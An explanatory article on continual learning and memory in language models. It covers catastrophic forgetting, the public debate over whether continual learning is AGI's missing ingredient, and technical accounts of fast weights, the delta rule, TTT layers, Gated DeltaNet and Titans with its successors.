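# Memory and continual learning in language models, 2024 to 2026: small steps or one missing insight?

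## What language models do not retain, and why it is called a missing ingredient

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from experience without losing earlier ones. People do this all their lives, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do very little of it. After a developer trains and releases a model, it starts every conversation in the same state, whatever happened in the last one. Researchers have steadily published proposals for changing this since 2024. There is also a public debate about whether continual learning is the main thing that separates today's systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do any intellectual work a person can do.

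### Weights and context window

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and computes which token probably comes next. It adds a token to the text and repeats the calculation. Its output depends on the network's weights and on the text in its context window.

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets. During training, a computer feeds the network text, measures how badly the network predicted each next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If θ is the full list of weights and L is the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where ∇L records how the error changes with each weight and η is a small number that sets the step size. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, history, chemistry and many programming languages, with most of this knowledge spread through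 the network rather than each fact stored in one place.

The context window is the text a model can read at once, such as the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. A model can learn a surprising amount from this text without any change to its trained weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, a model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar notation will often continue in that notation correctly.

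In ordinary use, nothing passes from the context window to the weights. The computer runs only the forward half of the calculation, from text to next token. It does not measure an error or update θ, so whatever the model picked up in a session is lost when the session ends. As Transformer, an AI news publication, explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, praise from a user does not change the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember someone is rereading notes that its provider keeps in a separate database. Developers also have reasons to keep the weights fixed. If every user's feedback changed them, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning users might slowly erode its original training.

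### Why new learning overwrites old

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after release, but a network trained on something new tends to lose what it could do before, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the standard statement of the problem. Tasks T₁, T₂ and so on arrive in order, each with its own data and error measure. At task k, the learner updates its parameters θ with little or no access to data from earlier tasks, but aims to keep the summed error low over all tasks from 1 to k. Ordinary training reduces only the error on the latest task.

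A toy network with two weights shows how training on a new task can undo an old one. The network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training on task A has set both weights to 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero, the error depends only on w₁, and training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets task B right but outputs 4 for task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on task B alone never lowers w₂. If task A had used the input (1, 0) and task B the input (0, 1), training on one would not have changed the weight the other used.

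In a large network, each input uses many weights at once, so collisions of this kind are hard to avoid. To reduce them, researchers mix old data back in (which is how one would reach 3 and −1 above), penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or set aside separate weights for the new material. All of these methods face a trade-off between stability and plasticity, because a model has to change enough to learn without forgetting what it already knows. A released language model is at one extreme, completely stable but unable to learn anything new.

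Brains seem to divide learning between a fast system and a slow one. According to Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly and is more like an artificial network. Several methods proposed since 2024 borrow this division.

### Longer input, lasting facts, new skills

Researchers use "memory" and "continual learning" for at least three different goals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A video editor who works for an interviewer, for example, has to meet all three. She has to follow a three-hour recording from start to finish and remember next month that the host hates long introductions. After half a year, she should also be better at choosing clips than when she started, in ways that neither she nor the host could fully write down.

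For a language model, the recording poses the problem of handling longer input. Everything relevant is present in one session, and the model doesn't have to retain anything afterward. Engineers can work on this by enlarging the context window or finding better ways to compress old text. They can test it by hiding a fact early in a long document and asking the model for it at the end.

The model must remember the host's dislike of introductions across sessions. This requires a store that outlasts the conversation, but a text file is enough. Hou and colleagues use persistence to decide what counts as learning after release. A model may answer a hard question better by computing for longer, yet be the same system when it finishes. By that standard, a method that changes some weights during a session and resets them afterwards helps with long input but retains nothing.

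Getting better at choosing clips means learning a skill from experience, which is the most demanding case. The learner has to notice what went well, work out why, and apply the improvement to new recordings without getting worse at something else. Remembering every past session perfectly would not guarantee any of this.

### The missing-ingredient claim

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, focused on skill in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast website, 2 June 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He scored them five out of ten, but was more bothered that they never improved, whatever feedback he gave. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things. He called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem", and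 guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel's best-known analogy is a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher then gives written notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never held the instrument. Patel argued that no notes would be good enough. (He used the analogy again in August 2026, in an essay predicting what continual learning will bring.) He granted that models do adapt within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph himself, the next suggestions were often good. But when a session ended, summaries of it tended to omit what mattered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary did not include the reason for it.

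This is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025, on tasks that are largely matters of taste. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that a little extra training would probably fix the models' problems with Patel's particular tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into a product. He thought people learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting efficiently in response. In his view, models were worse at both, but the difference was one of degree and they were improving.

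Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took Patel's side in an interview of 25 November 2025 that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. But the most basic fault he saw was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they need far more examples and carry less over to new cases. He argued that evolution cannot fully explain the human advantage. It has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare us for seeing and walking, but it cannot have prepared us for mathematics and programming, which people also learn quickly and reliably. He concluded that people probably have a better method of learning, and took this as a sign of "some machine learning principle" that he had opinions about but would not discuss. He allowed that neurons might do more computing than we think, which would make the principle harder to copy.

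Sutskever said that Patel was right to press the issue of continual learning. In his view, people know rather little and rely on learning as needed. He described a superintelligence that resembles an extremely able 15-year-old who is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor and learns by doing the job. It is hard to know how much weight to give a principle he has not disclosed, and he runs a company that is betting on unpublished ideas. Still, the difference between his claim and Patel's matters for judging the research, because if the fault lies in generalisation, a model could have a flawless lasting memory and still learn poorly.

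Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already answered Patel by then. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), which premiered on 30 July, the host read him the "huge problem" passage. Amodei replied that even a model that never learned anything new could transform the economy. Ten million Nobel laureates who could not read another textbook, he said, would still make a lot of discoveries in biology. He added that models do learn within the context window, and he saw no barrier in principle to a window of 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime. For the rest, he pointed to ways of updating the weights, such as an inner loop that learns within an episode and an outer loop that learns across episodes.

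Then came the remark that people have quoted since. Two years earlier reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle, and it had yielded to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Amodei thought there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was likewise "not as difficult as it seems" and would fall to scale plus a slightly different way of thinking. He did not say what the evidence was, and he sells the models in question. (His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and forecast a satisfying solution in 2026.)

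The two men were partly talking about different goals. A window of 100 million words addresses the problem of long input, while Patel was complaining about skill. They disagreed more directly when Patel interviewed Amodei in 2026. Amodei observed that users of coding models rarely complain that the model has not spent a year at the company, because it reads the whole codebase into its context and so immediately has knowledge that takes a new employee months to acquire. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because their working knowledge is already written down in the codebase, an external memory that few other jobs have. Amodei still saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, and doubted that it was strictly needed.

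### Many small steps or one decisive idea

An older dispute about how AI progress happens underlies this. It concerned AI as a whole, not memory in language models, but the positions people took also apply to a single missing ability.

On the granular view, a missing ability arrives through many small improvements. The economist Robin Hanson defended this view in a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large packages. He argued that, according to research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small innovations, with rare exceptions such as nuclear weapons, and that AI had so far looked no different. He proposed testing this with citation counts, which follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its most cited papers should lead the rest by more than is normal in other fields.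 He conceded in a later note that citations might track only a paper's rank within its field, which would make the test uninformative. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view by arguing that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse AGI would already change the world enormously.

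On the single-insight view, also called the lumpy view, a missing ability depends on one decisive idea, and work done before that idea is found brings the ability little closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that AI could improve very abruptly, cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned by playing against itself. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky stressed that the program threw out all of humanity's accumulated Go knowledge and played better for it. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, holds the most explicit recent version of the view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent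 within days or months on very little computing power, and says he still finds something close to it likely. He reasons that the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and that nobody has found it yet. A person who wants to run a restaurant works out how, but he expects that developers who want a language model to run one would have to collect data from successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant to train it in.

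### What hangs on the difference

In practice, how lumpy progress is affects how much warning people get. Bergal (2019), writing up a conversation with Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, said that if progress is not lumpy, big changes should not come without a lot of notice. Rivals can also keep pace with small steps, but Hanson himself says that a team that finds a large lump may jump far ahead of everyone else.

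Continual learning could produce an unusually large jump in ability, because it would be added to models that already know a great deal. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. He thought such a system might effectively become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt cautioned that this would happen more slowly if efficient learning needed a lot of computing power. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, safety tests done beforehand "may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

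The granular view does not imply slow change, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, doubles within four years and then within one. Small steps can also add up to a sudden result. One reader of Hanson's post noted that the first atomic bomb combined many separate improvements, none of which raised the maximum yield on its own, but which together took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

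Patel falls between the camps. He expects "a huge discontinuity" in the value of models once continual learning works. But he does not expect a single announcement that the problem is solved, because laboratories have strong reasons to release a new ability early, so a broken version should come well before a good one. A co-author of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that the broken version might be an extra round of training on fresh workplace data, run every week and later every day, until something more elegant replaces it. If continual learning develops this way, crude forms of it should already be appearing in the research literature.

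## Layers that are trained while they read: fast weights, the delta rule and TTT layers

Some network layers already change a few of their own weights as they process text. Most of the researchers who built them wanted to handle long documents with less computation, because attention, the mechanism language models normally use to look back over the context window, takes more computation with every token. Most were not trying to make a model that learns while in use.

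### The cost of looking back

An attention layer turns each token into three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far, and a function called softmax converts the match scores into shares that add up to one. The output is an average of the values, weighted by those shares. The layer keeps every key and value in a list, but the list grows with the text, and so does the time it takes to scan it for each new token. Doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

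A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size. Each token updates the state, and the layer computes its output from the state alone, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But the layer has to fit whatever is worth keeping from a million tokens into the same space it uses for ten. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on Mamba, a popular recurrent design at the time. A Transformer, the attention-based network behind most language models, kept getting better at predicting later tokens over a context of 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. This plateau matters because recurrent layers save money only on long texts.

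### Fast weights

One way to get more out of a fixed-size state is to make it a set of weights. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) describes two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network has ordinary weights, which change gradually during training. It outputs changes to the weights of the fast network, which can therefore treat the same input differently depending on what came before.

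In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) had already tested the method on the task of remembering where a car is parked. The owner parks in one of three slots and leaves for an unpredictable time. The slow network receives a brief signal for the slot, along with three other inputs that switch on and off at random. The fast network has only three weights, which connect one input, standing for "where is my car?", to one output per slot. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network had learned to strengthen the correct connection when the owner parked, so its own weights held the general skill of remembering parking slots while the fast weights held the current slot.

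The idea of rapidly changing weights goes back to the early 1980s. According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute such changes quickly, for itself or for another network. Schmidhuber himself introduced the first network that did. Other researchers had simplified the softmax to reduce the computation that attention requires, and the paper's main result is that the resulting method, linear attention, is equivalent to a fast-weight system.

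Without softmax, the attention output for a query q is the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·q) over all earlier tokens i. This equals Wq, where W is the matrix Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. For each new token, the layer adds vkᵀ to W and can then discard the key and value, so W stays the same size. W is a set of fast weights that the rest of the network writes to.

### The delta rule

Plain addition works perfectly as long as the keys are at right angles to one another. Keys with d dimensions can point in at most d such directions, so in a text of more than d tokens some keys must overlap, and a query for one value also returns parts of others. Addition also gives the layer no way to replace an outdated value.

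To fix this, Schlag and colleagues used an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960. For a key k and a value v, the delta rule changes W to

W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Here Wk is what the memory returns for k before the update, and Wk − v is the error. The rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, ½‖Wk − v‖², which is ordinary training applied to one small matrix and one example. The step size η sets how far the new value replaces the old one, and in Schlag and colleagues' version the network computes a new η for each token.

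In a small example, keys have two numbers, values have one, η = 1, and W starts at (0, 0). Storing the value 2 under the key (1, 0) gives W = (2, 0). The next value, 1, is stored under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first key. The memory already returns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for this key, so the error is 0.2, and the delta rule subtracts 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives W = (1.88, −0.16). Plain addition does not correct for what the memory already returns and gives W = (2.6, 0.8).

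| | Recall for (1, 0), correct value 2 | Recall for (0.6, 0.8), correct value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 1.88 | 1 |
| Plain addition | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Addition mixes the two memories, so the second is recalled at more than double its value. The delta rule stores the newer pair exactly and damages the older one slightly. This damage is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, as in the earlier two-weight network. Weights of (2, −0.25) would satisfy both pairs. A second pass over both pairs would raise the first recalled value to about 1.96, but the layer reads a text only once.

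The delta rule can also overwrite a stored value. If the value for the key (1, 0) changes from 2 to 5, the delta rule with η = 1 returns 5, while plain addition returns 7.

### TTT layers

In July 2024, Sun and colleagues observed that language models compress an enormous amount of text into a fixed number of weights, and do it well. So they made the state of a recurrent layer a small model f with weights W, and updated W with a step of training. They called this a test-time training (TTT) layer because W keeps changing while the finished model is in use.

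In the inner loop, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q for every token. It measures the error ‖f(k; W) − v‖², moves W a step in the direction that reduces it, and outputs f(q; W). The outer loop is the normal training of the whole network to predict the next token. It sets everything else, including the matrices that produce k, v and q, the starting weights W₀, and the inner step size. The outer loop backpropagates through the inner updates, so the network learns which features of a token to store to help with later predictions.

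Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of inner model. TTT-Linear uses a single matrix, and TTT-MLP uses a small two-layer neural network, which can represent more complicated relations between keys and values. The older methods are special cases of TTT layers, and *DeltaTTT* (2026) explains how for a matrix memory. If the layer computes each gradient from the weights as they stand after the previous token, the update is the delta rule. If it computes every gradient from the same starting point, W₀ = 0, the error for each token is −v and the update is plain addition, which is linear attention.

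Updating after every token is slow because modern chips are fast only when they can do many calculations in parallel. Sun and colleagues compromised by processing 16 tokens at a time, computing all 16 gradients from the weights at the end of the previous batch. A series of changes lowered the perplexity of a model with 125 million weights from 15.91 with linear attention to 11.09 with TTT-Linear. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The largest single gain, 1.70, came from switching from one batch covering the whole text to batches of 16. This is good evidence that comparing new material with what the memory already holds helps.

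The full experiments used models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, trained on 2.5 to 26 billion tokens, which was small even for 2024. The baselines were a Transformer and Mamba. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear was about level with both. With 8,000, both TTT versions predicted text better than Mamba for the same amount of computation, and the same was true with 32,000 tokens of books. The Transformer's perplexity was still good at 8,000 tokens, but it needed more computation. TTT-MLP made the best use of long text relative to its arithmetic, but it ran slowly because it moved so much data in and out of memory. Sun and colleagues conceded that inner models more complex than a matrix might never be worth the extra time. They also compared quality only by perplexity, so the results do not directly show whether a model could recall a particular fact from early in a text.

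They thought the inner loop had more in common with human learning than standard machine learning does, because people do not have a training phase followed by a test phase. The comparison is fair within one document. But W resets to the same W₀ at the start of every new sequence, so a TTT layer helps with longer input but keeps nothing for the next session.

### What Gated DeltaNet added

DeltaNet, a language model built on the delta rule, attracted little interest at first because it was slow to train. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) presented a faster training algorithm that processes many tokens at once. But DeltaNet still corrects one association at a time and has no quick way to clear out old ones when the subject changes.

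Mamba2, the successor to Mamba, had the opposite weakness. Before adding each new pair, it multiplies its entire state by a number α between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. This clears space, but it has to fade everything equally to forget one thing. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, December 2024) combines the two approaches. Its layer, Gated DeltaNet, first shrinks W to αW, then applies the delta rule to what remains. It makes a targeted correction and leaves the rest alone when α is close to 1, but wipes the memory when α is close to 0. In the worked example, an α of 0.5 before the second pair would leave W at (1.24, 0.32). The new value would still come back as exactly 1, but the old one would fade from 2 to 1.24.

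Yang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-weight model of each design on the same 100 billion tokens. They then hid one item in a long text and asked each model to retrieve it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Hidden item and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
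| Long random identifier in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler contains almost nothing else to store, so letting the memory fade can only hurt recall, and DeltaNet does best. Real essays fill the memory with material that might matter, and DeltaNet does worse on them because it has no way to clear that material. Gated DeltaNet does well with both kinds of filler, but even it fails to retrieve the long identifier nearly three times out of four.

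The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. When the models had to extract answers from real documents cut to 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 percent, Mamba2 29.8 and a plain Transformer 37.0. A fixed-size state evidently still loses details that a full list of keys and values would keep, even in a text of a few pages. A hybrid that combined Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 layers with attention over a short window did best, at 40.1 percent. Developers have since adopted similar mixtures. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), only a quarter of the layers use full attention.

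This line of work seems to fit the granular view. The delta rule, from 1960, was added to a fast-weight design from the early 1990s, a faster algorithm made the combination practical, and a forgetting mechanism from a rival design made it competitive. *Depth Memory* (2026) mentions further refinements such as DeltaProduct, which takes several gradient steps per token, and Preconditioned DeltaNet, which adjusts each step to the shape of the error. All of these changes improve recall within a session, but none addresses learning across sessions.

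### Whether the layers memorise at all

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that a TTT layer does not work as usually described, with the inner loop storing pairs of keys and values in W and the query looking them up. They reason that if it did, better storage should produce a better model, and deliberately bad storage should ruin it. Yu Sun, who led the 2024 work, reviewed an early version of the paper.

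Liu and colleagues tested two later designs with public code, LaCT and ViTTT. They used LaCT both as a language model and to generate new views of a scene from existing pictures, and they used ViTTT to classify images. They first gave already trained models extra inner training steps. The inner error fell, as expected, but the models got worse at their tasks. This is their weakest finding, because the rest of each network had been trained to work with a particular number of steps, and they attribute the decline to that mismatch.

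In their most striking experiment, they reversed the inner loop so that each step increased the error, then retrained the models from scratch so the other weights could adapt. Both models improved slightly. LaCT's perplexity on text fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and ViTTT's accuracy rose from 79.34 to 79.61 percent. Next they replaced the query with the key, which would wreck ordinary attention because each token would mostly attend to itself. LaCT's perplexity was 16.18 and ViTTT's accuracy was 79.18 percent. They also found that the queries and keys in a trained LaCT model lie in clearly different regions, so the inner network is always queried with inputs unlike those it trained on.

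To explain this, they proved that a broad class of TTT layers can be rewritten as linear attention, provided the inner network's last layer is linear and has no bias term. The output then has the form q̂(S₀ + Σ k̂ᵢᵀv̂ᵢ), where S₀ is the starting state and q̂, k̂ and v̂ are transformed versions of the query, key and value. The outer loop shapes these transformations. Reversing the inner loop flips the sign of v̂, which the outer loop learns to compensate for. Using the key as the query is also harmless, because the inner network transforms the key differently before and after the update.

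Liu and colleagues then simplified LaCT one piece at a time. Updating only the last layer of the inner network cut perplexity to 15.93, the lowest of any version. Removing every refinement left plain linear attention, with a perplexity of 16.80. That is 0.87 worse than the best version but only 0.37 worse than the original, and the layer's speed rose from 4.3 million tokens a second to about 125 million. Designers had added many of these refinements to make the memory more faithful, but most of them did little to improve results on these tasks.

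These layers may still store information. Linear attention is itself a crude memory for pairs of keys and values, as Schlag and colleagues had shown five years before. The evidence is against the stronger claim that these layers work by fitting the pairs as accurately as possible, and that a more elaborate inner learner will therefore remember more.

There is also reason to doubt that the reversal experiment carries over to the delta rule. LaCT and ViTTT use an inner objective that only rewards outputs pointing in the same direction as v, rather than the squared recall error. For a simple matrix memory, this amounts to plain addition. Reversing it turns addition into subtraction, so the worked example would return −2.6 and −2.2, which is the same information with a minus sign. Reversing the delta rule would instead make each step magnify the error it should have corrected. For example, storing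 the value 2 three times under the key (1, 0) with η = 1 would produce −2, then −6, then −14. The theorem does cover delta-rule layers, but only because it allows v̂ to depend on what the memory already contains, a dependence that plain addition lacks.

The choice of measurements also matters, because two layers can predict text equally well on average but differ greatly in how well they recall a particular fact. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 had almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text (16.42 and 16.56), but Gated DeltaNet found the passkey 92 percent of the time and Mamba2 30 percent. Liu and colleagues report perplexity, image quality and classification accuracy, none of which requires a model to find a particular fact.

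Liu and colleagues expect their result to extend to Titans, which has a deeper memory network inside the model, because Titans meets the conditions of their theorems. They did not test this because they had no public implementation to use.

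## Titans and its successors: a memory network inside the model

A TTT layer has to fit both the exact wording of the last sentence and the gist of the last hundred pages into one fixed-size state. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), which Google researchers posted at the end of 2024, uses attention for the most recent text and a small neural network for what came earlier. The network keeps training while the model reads. *Titans* calls the two parts short-term and long-term memory, though "long-term" here means long by the standards of a single document.

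### How the memory writes, forgets and reads

The memory is a network M, normally with two or more layers. As in a TTT layer, each token supplies a key k, a value v and a query q, and the recall error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this error "surprise". The gradient is small if M already returns something close to v, because the token then contains little new information. A large error produces a large gradient, which changes the memory a lot. They took the idea from psychology, where people remember unexpected events better.

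Two updates follow each token:

S ← μS − η∇ℓ

M ← αM + S

The first line multiplies the new gradient by a step size η and combines it with a fraction μ of the previous change, a carry-over known as momentum. The second shrinks the existing memory to a fraction α and adds the result. The rest of the network computes μ, η and α for every token, so it can drop the momentum when the subject shifts (μ near 0) or wipe the memory (α near 0). To read from memory, the layer runs the query q through M without changing M and outputs M(q). Setting μ to 0 and α to 1 gives Sun and colleagues' TTT-MLP. If μ is 0 and M is a single matrix, the layer is almost Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting to the delta rule.

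Momentum is therefore the new part. The argument for it is that the gradient may soon become tiny after a startling passage, so the memory would miss what comes next, whereas a startled person stays alert for a while. The equations match this argument only loosely, because the term μS repeats the change made for the startling token but does not enlarge the changes for the tokens after it. Momentum spreads each write over several tokens. Suppose μ is 0.5, nothing decays, and a matrix memory returns 0 for a key when it should return 2. A half-size step brings the answer to 1, and if the next tokens have unrelated keys, the carried-over changes add 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards 2. A full-size step would overshoot towards 4, so the network has to learn step sizes that suit its momentum.

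Each of these parts does seem to help. In Behrouz and colleagues' tests, removing momentum raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0 and cut accuracy on a long-text task from 92.7 to 87.1 percent. Removing decay hurt both scores about as much. Replacing the deep network with a single matrix raised perplexity to 28.5 and cut accuracy to 85.3 percent, so depth mattered most for long texts. But removing a short convolution, a routine component that mixes neighbouring tokens, also raised perplexity, to 28.7, which means some of the model's quality comes from parts unrelated to the theory of surprise.

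### Three ways to join memory and attention

Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements. The one that did best on long texts is Memory as Context, which cuts the text into segments and handles each segment in four steps:

1. The layer turns the segment's tokens into queries and reads the memory as it stood after the previous segment. This produces a series of vectors, h.
2. It puts h in front of the segment, and in front of h it puts a few more vectors that are the same for every text.
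3. Attention runs over the whole row. A token can draw on its neighbours and on what the memory returned, or ignore the memory if it returned nothing useful.
4. The memory trains on the output of attention. The layer then reads the updated memory and uses the result to adjust its final output.

Suppose a contract defines a term on page 3 and uses it on page 90. When the model processes the segment from page 90, it queries the memory for the term, gets back an approximation of what the memory stored from page 3, and uses attention to combine this with the nearby words. Because the memory trains on what attention has already filtered, it should waste less of its limited space. The fixed vectors in step 2 are confusingly called "persistent memory". Ordinary training sets them, and they never change in use.

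Memory as Gate runs the memory and sliding-window attention in parallel, then mixes their outputs. Memory as Layer passes the text through the memory first, then applies attention only to the memory's output. Most earlier hybrids used this arrangement, but it had the lowest average accuracy of the three on common-sense questions.

### What the first experiments found

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. At that size, Memory as Gate reached a perplexity of 18.6 on Wikipedia text, against 25.2 for a Transformer, 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet and 19.9 for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention. Average accuracy on eight language and common-sense tasks was 52.5 percent for both Memory as Context and Memory as Gate, 51.4 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 48.6 for the Transformer. So Titans led its closest rival by about one point. (The published average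 for TTT, 47.3, is a mistake. Its eight scores average 49.4.)

The differences were much larger when the models had to find one item hidden in 16,000 tokens, four times the length they had trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Passkey | Number | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
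| Titans, memory alone | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, Memory as Context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

The second-to-last row is the most impressive because that model has no attention. The last row is harder to interpret because none of the three rivals has attention either. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported figures for hybrids. On the number test at 16,000 tokens, Mamba with a window of attention scored 95.6 percent and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 95.8. Titans has a clearer lead on the hardest version, where Memory as Context scored 95.6 percent at 8,000 tokens and these hybrids scored 84.0 and 88.4.

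Behrouz and colleagues made their boldest claim about BABILong, a benchmark in which a model must combine several facts scattered through a very long document to answer a question. They reported that a small Titans model beat GPT-4, and also a version of Llama 3.1 that had about 70 times as many weights and could search the document for relevant passages. They also said that Titans works on contexts of more than two million tokens. However, they had trained the small model on the benchmark's tasks, while GPT-4 had no such training. The result shows that the memory can hold a few facts of a known kind across a lot of irrelevant text. It is weaker evidence that Titans can read a long document well when nobody has specified in advance which parts matter.

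Each conversation also needs its own M and S, because they depend on what that session contains, whereas all users share the ordinary weights. A provider with a thousand open conversations therefore stores a thousand copies. A two-layer memory whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input has 8d² weights for vectors of d numbers. Attention stores 2d numbers per token, so M takes up roughly as much space as the keys and values of 4d tokens, and M and S together take up as much as those of 8d tokens. If d is 1,000, the memory saves space only on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. Narrower memories take up less space but hold less.

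### What each successor repaired

The first follow-up, *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, April 2025), explored alternatives to the squared error. The gradient of the squared error grows with the size of the mistake, so one outlier token can shift the whole memory. The paper presented a framework called Miras, in which a designer chooses a memory structure, an error measure, a forgetting rule and a method of updating. The researchers noticed that almost every existing model used either the squared error or a simple dot product, and they built three models that change the error measure or the forgetting rule. Yaad uses the squared error for small mistakes, but its gradient stops growing once a mistake passes a learned threshold. Moneta uses the cube of the error, which gives large mistakes even more influence. Memora keeps the squared error but has a new forgetting rule,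 which keeps the memory's weights positive and their sum constant.

Yaad and Moneta change the treatment of surprise in opposite directions, yet both reportedly beat the Transformer and the recurrent baselines. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the exact inner objective matters less than one would expect. Whether Miras improved on Titans is also doubtful. In the ATLAS comparison of models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, Memora has slightly worse perplexity than the Titans memory alone (15.9 against 15.6) and lower average accuracy (55.9 against 56.8 percent).

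ATLAS itself, from May 2025, addressed three limits. Titans corrects its memory for one token at a time, apart from what momentum carries over. ATLAS uses what its designers call the Omega rule, which reduces the summed error over the last c tokens:

Σ γᵢ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖²

Each γᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and lets the network leave out irrelevant tokens. With c = 1, this is the delta rule. In the earlier example, where storing a second pair slightly damaged the first, a larger c would let the next update repair the first pair.

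The second limit is capacity, which for a matrix memory depends on the number of dimensions in its keys. ATLAS expands each key by multiplying its entries together, so (a, b) becomes (1, a, b, a², ab, b²), and up to six keys can be independent instead of two. It also replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update so that a few strong directions do not dominate the rest.

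The benefit on ordinary text was small. At 1.3 billion weights, ATLAS had a perplexity of 15.0 and an average accuracy of 57.6 percent, compared with 15.6 and 56.8 percent for the Titans memory. The difference was clearer on extremely long inputs. On BABILong, again after training on the task, the two scored about the same up to one million tokens, but at ten million Titans' accuracy dropped while ATLAS stayed above 80 percent.

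Neither follow-up made these models quick to train. A memory network learns best from small batches of text, typically 16 to 64 tokens, but these leave a modern chip more than 90 percent idle. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, November 2025) paired one global memory, which updates every 2,048 tokens, with several local memories that update far more often. Much of the speed comes from resetting the local memories to a learned starting state every few thousand tokens. They lose what they had stored, but the computer can process different stretches of text at the same time.

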